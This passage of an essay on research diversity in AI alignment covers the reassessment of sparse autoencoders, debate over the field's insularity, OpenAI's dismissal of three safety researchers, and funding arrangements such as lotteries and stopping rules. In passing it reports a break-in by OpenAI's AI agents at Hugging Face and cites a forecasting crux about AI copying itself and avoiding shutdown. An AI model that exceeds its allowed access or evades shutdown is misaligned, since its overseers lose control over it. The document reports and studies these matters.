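Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, which suggests the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The method did help the team find flaws in their data, such as formatting differences that gave the answer away, though they thought they could have found these by other means.

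Smith and colleagues did not consider this result sufficient by itself, and also cited three negative results from other projects, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). If a real advance would lose a comparison like this half the time, and a useless method would lose nine times in ten, each loss divides the odds that the method is an advance by 1.8, and four independent losses divide them by about 10. However, two of the DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and agreement is weaker evidence when the same people produce it, as in the study of drugs and genes described earlier. If those two results count as one, the odds fall by a factor of about 6.

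The team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had "over-invested" in them, but did not say that everyone should stop. They listed questions still worth studying and said they might return if somebody made progress on the method's main problems. They wrote that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

Later evidence has been mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) got around the missing list of concepts by testing autoencoders on an artificial problem whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and published a new variant.

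This episode looks healthier than most of the historical cases. The first major reversal came about a year and a half after the method became popular, when researchers who had invested heavily in it published evidence against their own work. Other groups kept testing the method, so the field is not locked in. But the reversal was quick partly because the task was detecting harmful requests, where linear probes had already set a clear standard. A researcher who values sparse autoencoders for exploring unfamiliar behaviour could reasonably say that this is the wrong test.

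The reassessment is also part of a larger change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks to solving specific safety problems with measurable progress. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar move at Anthropic, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. By the 2025 review's estimates, two to seven times as many people worked on reverse engineering as on pragmatic interpretability. If others follow the two companies, researchers who still favour reverse engineering could soon go from being the majority to being persistent dissenters.

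The two teams may have judged the evidence correctly, and their reasons may overlap because they face the same problems. But two large employers changed direction within a year, which is also what a cascade would look like from outside. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how much Anthropic's decision depended on its own results and how much on DeepMind's.

### The charge of insularity

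Critics have long worried that alignment researchers share too many assumptions. One early argument was that if newcomers must first read and accept the ideas of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, everyone is likely to make the same mistakes. In the earlier calculations, dissenters who shared a possible mistake were worth less than the same number of independent ones, and the same applies to researchers in the majority.

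Some researchers replied that they had entered the field by other routes, and that many of its leading figures knew these ideas but accepted only some of them. This only partly answers the objection, because a person can learn from a book which questions to ask and still disagree with it.

Celia Ford makes a related criticism in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. She argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and so left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. One reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed, saying the community rewards quick progress within existing ideas and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

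Other readers thought the criticism was some years out of date. They pointed out that researchers now work in companies, government institutes, start-ups, charities and universities, and that training programmes advertise far outside the original community. One mentioned a £15 million grant programme at the UK AI Security Institute that could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Another doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison.

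The list of organisations supports these replies on institutions, but people at many different institutions can still share the same beliefs. A better test would be whether they predict different results from the same experiment. Neither side offers such evidence, and shared AI tools could make researchers' choices more alike even as the number of employers grows.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

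The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

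The public record does not show which account is right. In both, the dispute was over conduct and information, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI was ending a line of research because it thought the approach was wrong. By their own account, the three were dissenting from their employer, but they were not dissenting from most alignment researchers, since monitoring AI systems is a mainstream aim in the field.

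The researchers' dismissal could still reduce dissent. They said they feared that communications about it had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know which messages broke the rules may also avoid sending permitted ones. In the models, the most damaging result would be weaker contact with outside evaluators such as METR, who can produce evidence that company staff have no incentive to look for.

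### Who is dissenting from whom

Alignment has no single majority view, and some of its best-known critics disagree with each other more than with the people in between. evhub, an Anthropic researcher, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). This is probably close to the prevailing view at the AI companies.

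John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argues that most of the field works on what is easy and neglects the problems that would matter most if AI became much more capable. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly wrote that large parts of the field do not even aim at work that could solve misalignment, but said this complaint was not mainly about pragmatic interpretability.

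Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objects to calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" because the word can shield a theory from tests. If a theory's supporters can excuse every failed prediction by saying that the field is young, no result will count against the theory, and they become immovable agents in the models' terms.

Wentworth worries that quick feedback attracts people to problems whose solutions won't help with more capable systems, so benchmark scores will improve while the danger stays the same. Turner has the opposite worry, that researchers without feedback could spend decades on a mistaken theory. A field could make both errors at once in different programmes.

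A third group rejects premises that most alignment researchers share. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, for example, have argued that AI is easy to control because developers can inspect and change every part of a neural network and choose what it learns from. Theirs is a minority view among alignment researchers, but possibly not among machine-learning researchers in general. Whether it counts as dissent depends on where one draws the boundary of the community.

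| Position | Majority that it opposes | Form of dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Researchers who mainly study current models | Speech and pursuit |
| Turner | Theorists who resist tests, probably a minority of the field today | Speech |
| Belrose and Pope | Alignment researchers in general | Belief and speech |
| Continued reverse engineering of whole networks | The DeepMind and Anthropic teams since their changes of direction | Pursuit |
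| The three dismissed researchers | OpenAI's management, by their account | Speech |

Only two of the five rows involve pursuit. A community could invite all these critics to speak and still have almost nobody collecting evidence on the approaches they favour.

### Where the field lies in the models

The table compares alignment research in late 2026 with the conditions under which the models show the most harm.

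| Condition | Where the models show most harm | Alignment research | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 3 to 10 researchers | 750 to 800 in all, but only about 10 in the smallest programmes | Estimated from 2025 lists |
| Sharing of results | Everyone sees everything | Nearly so for public results, less so inside companies | Guessed |
| Separation into camps | Few links, with distrust or strong conformity | 83 per cent of co-author links stay within safety or within ethics | Measured, but not for factions within alignment |
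| Amount of data | A few trials, or many trials of nearly equal options | Hundreds of trials in days for some faults, almost none for systems people cannot check | Training time measured, the rest guessed |
| Gap between approaches | Usually 1 percentage point or less | Unknown | Guessed |
| Pressure to conform | Strong enough to outweigh the evidence | Unknown | Anecdotes |
| Concentrated control | One decision ends the only work on an approach | Five employers have about a third of the staff, and funders' shares are unknown | Employers estimated, funders guessed |

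The whole field is too large to resemble Zollman's groups, but single programmes are similar to them in size and probably in how widely they share results. How much better one approach is than another is the hardest condition to estimate, because rival programmes often disagree about what to measure. It also matters most, since eight people who each run 20 informative trials a year could detect a ten-point advantage in about a year, but would need four years to detect a five-point advantage and 97 to detect a one-point advantage.

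## Arrangements that keep rival work going and end it on time

A research programme of eight people may need years to show whether its approach is better, and by then most of the field may have moved on. Funders have to support the work during those years and stop if it fails. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) review the mechanisms that preserve variety in models of scientific communities and ask which, if any, should become policy.

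### Why isolation, stubbornness and distrust make poor policy

To limit communication, a field would have to hold fewer conferences, slow down its journals or cut travel money. Wu and O'Connor agree with Rosenstock and colleagues that this is a poor remedy, and add that it violates the norm that academic scientists share their results.

Wu and O'Connor make an exception for short periods of isolation that stop errors from spreading. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams image a black hole separately, each with its own method, before comparing results. Because the teams had not influenced one another, the similarity of their images was stronger evidence. But all four teams studied the same question, so the isolation protected a variety of methods rather than theories.

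Wu and O'Connor accept that a little stubbornness or confirmation bias can help a community, and that training people out of it might do harm. They still advise against encouraging it, because these traits are hard to adjust and real communities have polarised over matters of fact. They also cite Santana (2021), who argues that stubborn scientists can damage public trust when they contradict a consensus. They warn against reading Fazelpour and Steel's simulations as a reason to increase distrust. They also oppose ignoring a marginalised group, whose members may get no credit for what they learn.

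All these methods keep people working on different things by keeping their beliefs different. Wu and O'Connor point out that a community could instead agree that a few laboratories will always test the less promising options and report the results to everyone else. Work on those options would then continue even if everyone agreed about which option looked best.

### Funders, companies and overlooked researchers

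Funders are best placed to organise such an agreement. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders spend most of their money on the most promising theories and reserve smaller amounts for the others, with larger reserves where accuracy matters more than speed. If one funder puts everything into a single topic, others can fund different topics. Laboratories with expensive equipment cannot easily switch topics, so giving them long grants may be the cheapest way to keep a rival approach going. People who take on unpromising work are less likely to make a discovery, so Wu and O'Connor think funders might owe them compensation.

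Their next proposal concerns companies, which fund 72 per cent of research and development in the United States. In a model by Wu, a small group that reads everyone's results but keeps its own secret gains the same advantage as the ignored group described earlier, and the rest may settle on the worse option. Requiring companies to publish would correct this but could discourage them from doing the research, so Wu and O’Connor suggest delaying publication or protecting the results with patents. For alignment, the requirement could begin with failed safety methods, which probably have less commercial value than model designs.

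They also recommend promoting the work of marginalised scholars. In interviews by Settles and colleagues (2019), academics of colour at a mostly white institution described colleagues who devalued their topics and methods. Drawing attention to such work takes little effort and wrongs nobody. But the models support it only where the overlooked group has been reading everyone else's results, and not every unpopular school has done so.

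### Lotteries and guaranteed shares

A funder that wants to support rival approaches must choose among proposals, and peer reviewers are unreliable judges of unfamiliar ones. Luck affects even their routine decisions. Graves and colleagues (2011) resampled the reviewers' scores for an Australian funder 1,000 times, and only 255 of the 620 funded proposals would have been funded every time.

In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin tested lotteries by simulating 50 years of funding. The simulation placed possible projects on a map, with similar projects close together and more important ones higher. Grants lasted two to seven years. When a grant ended, its holder proposed the best neighbouring project and competed with newcomers, who started at random places. Simulated peer reviewers could see only projects within two steps of earlier work, and they chose the highest of these.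 Avin based this limit on evidence that real reviewers' scores fall sharply once more than 70 per cent of a proposal's key terms are new.

On large maps, a lottery produced more important results than peer review because it sent people to places the reviewers could not see. Choosing on merit was best when reviewers could see the whole map. A mixed system, which gave half the money to the best visible projects and half by lottery to projects out of sight, did better than peer review even when reviewers could see four or five steps away.

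Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objects that Avin replaced everyone who lost a grant with a newcomer who had a completely new idea. Real newcomers usually train in existing laboratories. Sakamoto simulated 20 scientists, each of whom left only after going two rounds without doing research. Part of the money went to the five best performers, and the rest went either to five lottery winners or to all 20 in equal shares.

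The equal share protects people who are between discoveries. Suppose the funder has 20 units of money for 20 scientists, and one unit pays for one project on average. A scientist who receives one unit every round has a 37 per cent chance of completing nothing in a given round and a 14 per cent chance of completing nothing in two rounds in a row. If a lottery in each round gives five winners four units each instead, a scientist who depends on this money has a 57 per cent chance of completing nothing in her first two rounds, mostly because she is likely to lose both lotteries.

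When fewer than about a fifth of newcomers came from other fields, dividing money equally worked clearly better than a lottery, but above that level the two did nearly equally well. In a field closed to outsiders, communities with equal shares did best in the long run when only 20 to 40 per cent of the money was competitive. In alignment, graduates of fellowships run by existing teams would count as insiders, so a small guaranteed share may protect rival work better than an occasional large lottery prize.

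Some funders already use lotteries. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) lists New Zealand's Explorer Grants, which began in 2013, and schemes at the Volkswagen Foundation and in another New Zealand programme, which adopted random selection in 2017. Reviewers can remove weak proposals and then draw lots among the rest. *Funding Research Randomly* (2026) compares this modified lottery with peer review and a pure lottery, and finds trade-offs between the quality, cost, impartiality and fairness of the choices.

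### Separate groups that meet at intervals

A field can also let groups work apart for a while and then compare results. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map over 17 rounds. Some people saw their partners' routes in every round, some in every third round and some never. In a second set of trials, people could press a button to reload their own best route.

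| Contact with partners | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Found the shortest route when people could reload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

The difference between 48.3 and 44.1 per cent could easily be due to chance. But on average, people with occasional contact found routes as good as those found by people with constant contact, while people who never saw their partners' routes found worse ones. Occasional contact therefore combined the main advantages of the other two arrangements.

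The largest improvements came when people saw each other's routes after a break. Even the person with the best route improved, because their partners' worse routes contained correct sections that it lacked. A research approach that is losing overall may likewise have solved a part of the problem that the leading approach has not. The reload button, which let people return to their best route, removed the advantage of breaks because people who had it tried 20 to 30 per cent fewer routes. Research groups that all start from the best published method may lose variety in the same way, however rarely they meet.

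Smaldino and colleagues describe a similar result from Derex and Boyd's experiment, in which players combined ingredients into potions and could use a successful potion as an ingredient in the next. Small groups that met only occasionally did better than a population in which everyone saw everything, because the groups could develop different recipes and then combine them.

Players in both experiments could try again almost at once, whereas a research group may need years to get a result. Hiding results for that long would do far too much harm. Following Rosenstock and colleagues' proposal to share results but delay acting on them, groups could read everything and keep to their own plans until an agreed date. Bernstein and colleagues did not test this version, and people who can see a rival's success may find it hard to keep to their plans.

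### Asking opponents what would change their minds

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement or to design a test that both sides accept. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

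Eleven participants were sceptics. Nine of them were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, and two were specialists. The other eleven participants were specialists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism community had suggested these eleven. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

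| | Sceptics (median) | Worried participants (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small change in the first two rows had little to do with the debate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

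The sceptics and the worried group still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and doubted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

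Participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their views the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points on average. Questions that mattered to one side often mattered little to the other. Sceptics mostly wanted to see demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the questions that would most change the worried group's views concerned alignment research.

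Each side also thought it would be informative to see whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because when trusted people change their minds, it suggests they have learned something new. But no one will change their mind if everyone waits for someone else to do so first.

The results resemble those of other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34 per cent of participants said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Participants refined their theories more often than they abandoned them.

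A field without a paradigm has another difficulty, which *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes in consciousness research. When theories try to explain different things, an experiment may test one directly, while supporters of the others have to add assumptions before they can predict anything. A test that everyone accepts may then concern only a minor part of each theory.

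An adversarial collaboration mainly preserves speech, and it produces new evidence only if it leads to an experiment. It can still give a funder a useful record of which results would change each side's mind and by how much. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25 per cent and finds a question with a 20 per cent chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7 per cent. Once she has written this down, she cannot easily dismiss the answer.

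### Deciding in advance when to stop

The arrangements differ in what they protect and in whether anything brings them to an end.

| Arrangement | What it preserves | Main cost | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less communication | Belief, and through it pursuit | Everyone learns more slowly | When enough evidence has spread |
| Stubbornness or distrust | Belief, and through it pursuit | Evidence has less influence | When people change their minds, if they do |
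| Reserved share of funding | Pursuit | Work on an approach that is probably worse | When the funder decides |
| Lottery | Pursuit by the winners | Money for some weak projects | When the grant runs out |
| Equal basic share | Pursuit on a small scale | Less money for the best projects | When the researcher leaves or changes topic |
| Separate groups that meet | Pursuit | Duplicated work between meetings | When the groups adopt the same approach |
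| Adversarial collaboration | Speech | Time | On the agreed date |

None of these arrangements ends *because* the rival approach has failed a fair test. A lottery grant may expire just before a breakthrough, and a funder may keep renewing a reserved share out of habit. A stopping rule makes support depend on such a test. Before the work starts, the funder, the dissenters and some of their critics agree on what to measure, how many trials to run, who will judge the results and which results would end or renew support.

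When a funder ends a programme, it stops paying for work on the approach, but the researchers can still publish all their data, argue that the decision was wrong and move to other projects. Colleagues continue to read their work. If the decision was a mistake, somebody can then restart the programme from a full record.

### A funder with 20 researchers

Suppose a funder pays 17 researchers to work on the favoured approach, which succeeds half the time, and three to work on a rival that they hope will succeed 60 per cent of the time. (The earlier formula also gave a minority of three for a group of 20, under one set of assumptions.) Each of the three runs 20 informative trials a year. Everyone agrees on a review after 150 trials, which will take two and a half years:

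- With 86 successes or more, the funder doubles the programme to six people.
- With 75 or fewer, the funder ends it.
- With 76 to 85, the three run another 150 trials. The funder then doubles the programme if they have at least 165 successes in all 300 trials, and otherwise ends it.

The binomial distribution gives the probability of each outcome.

| Rival's true success rate | Ends at first review | Continues to second review | Doubles at first review | Doubles at either review |
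|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 42% | 4% | 7% |
| 55% | 13% | 56% | 31% | 56% |
| 60% | 1% | 22% | 77% | 97% |

The programme uses 15 per cent of the funder's staff for two and a half years, or five years if it continues. A rival approach that is as good as its supporters hope will almost certainly survive, and one that offers no advantage has a 7 per cent chance of growing. But if the rival is better by five points, the funder will wrongly end it 44 per cent of the time. The agreement should therefore also list what would reopen the question, such as a success by an outside group or a faster way to run trials. If trials became three times as fast, three people could repeat the first 150 trials in ten months.

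Agreeing on the measure beforehand restrains both sides. The funder cannot cite a change in fashion as a reason to end the programme after 80 successes, and the dissenters cannot call 70 successes promising. They also have to raise any objections to the measure before they know the result. In the reassessment of sparse autoencoders, by contrast, supporters could still say afterwards that detecting harmful requests was the wrong test.

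The 17 researchers on the favoured approach need a stopping rule too. If only the dissenters face a review, the favoured approach can keep failing indefinitely. In the earlier calculation, a period in which neither approach solved the problem was a reason to divide the 20 people equally.

Counting successes works better for choosing between two finished methods than for judging work on an unfinished one. Wu and O'Connor imagine a drug that is worse than its rival when used alone but excellent when combined with another therapy. Testing the drug alone would end the work too soon, as in the earlier three-choice example. A funder could instead check progress towards the combination, for example whether the team has made a missing component work by the agreed date.

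### People who dissent for the money

If funders reserve money for unpopular approaches, some people will adopt those approaches to get it. Their motives matter less than they would in a discussion, where appointed devil's advocates were less useful than sincere dissenters, because a trial gives the same information whatever the motive of the person running it.

Insincere dissenters cause harm if they do little work. In the group of 20, under the assumptions that made three the best size for the minority, the three would add 3.8 percentage points to the chance of success if they worked on the favoured approach and 5.2 if they worked hard on the rival. The funder therefore gains from keeping them on the rival only if they do at least 70 per cent as much as a committed team would. In a community of 100, where the favoured approach is already crowded, ten dissenters would be worth having even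 if they did far less.

More seriously, dissenters may inflate their results or prolong the debate to keep their grants. Screening applicants for bad motives would run into the same problem as the criteria for harmful dissent, so funders do better to change what they reward. They can pay for completed and fully reported trials, whatever the results, and have somebody outside the programme repeat a sample of them. They can also promise the three researchers other work if the programme ends, because otherwise even a sincere dissenter with 74 successes has a strong reason to find two more.
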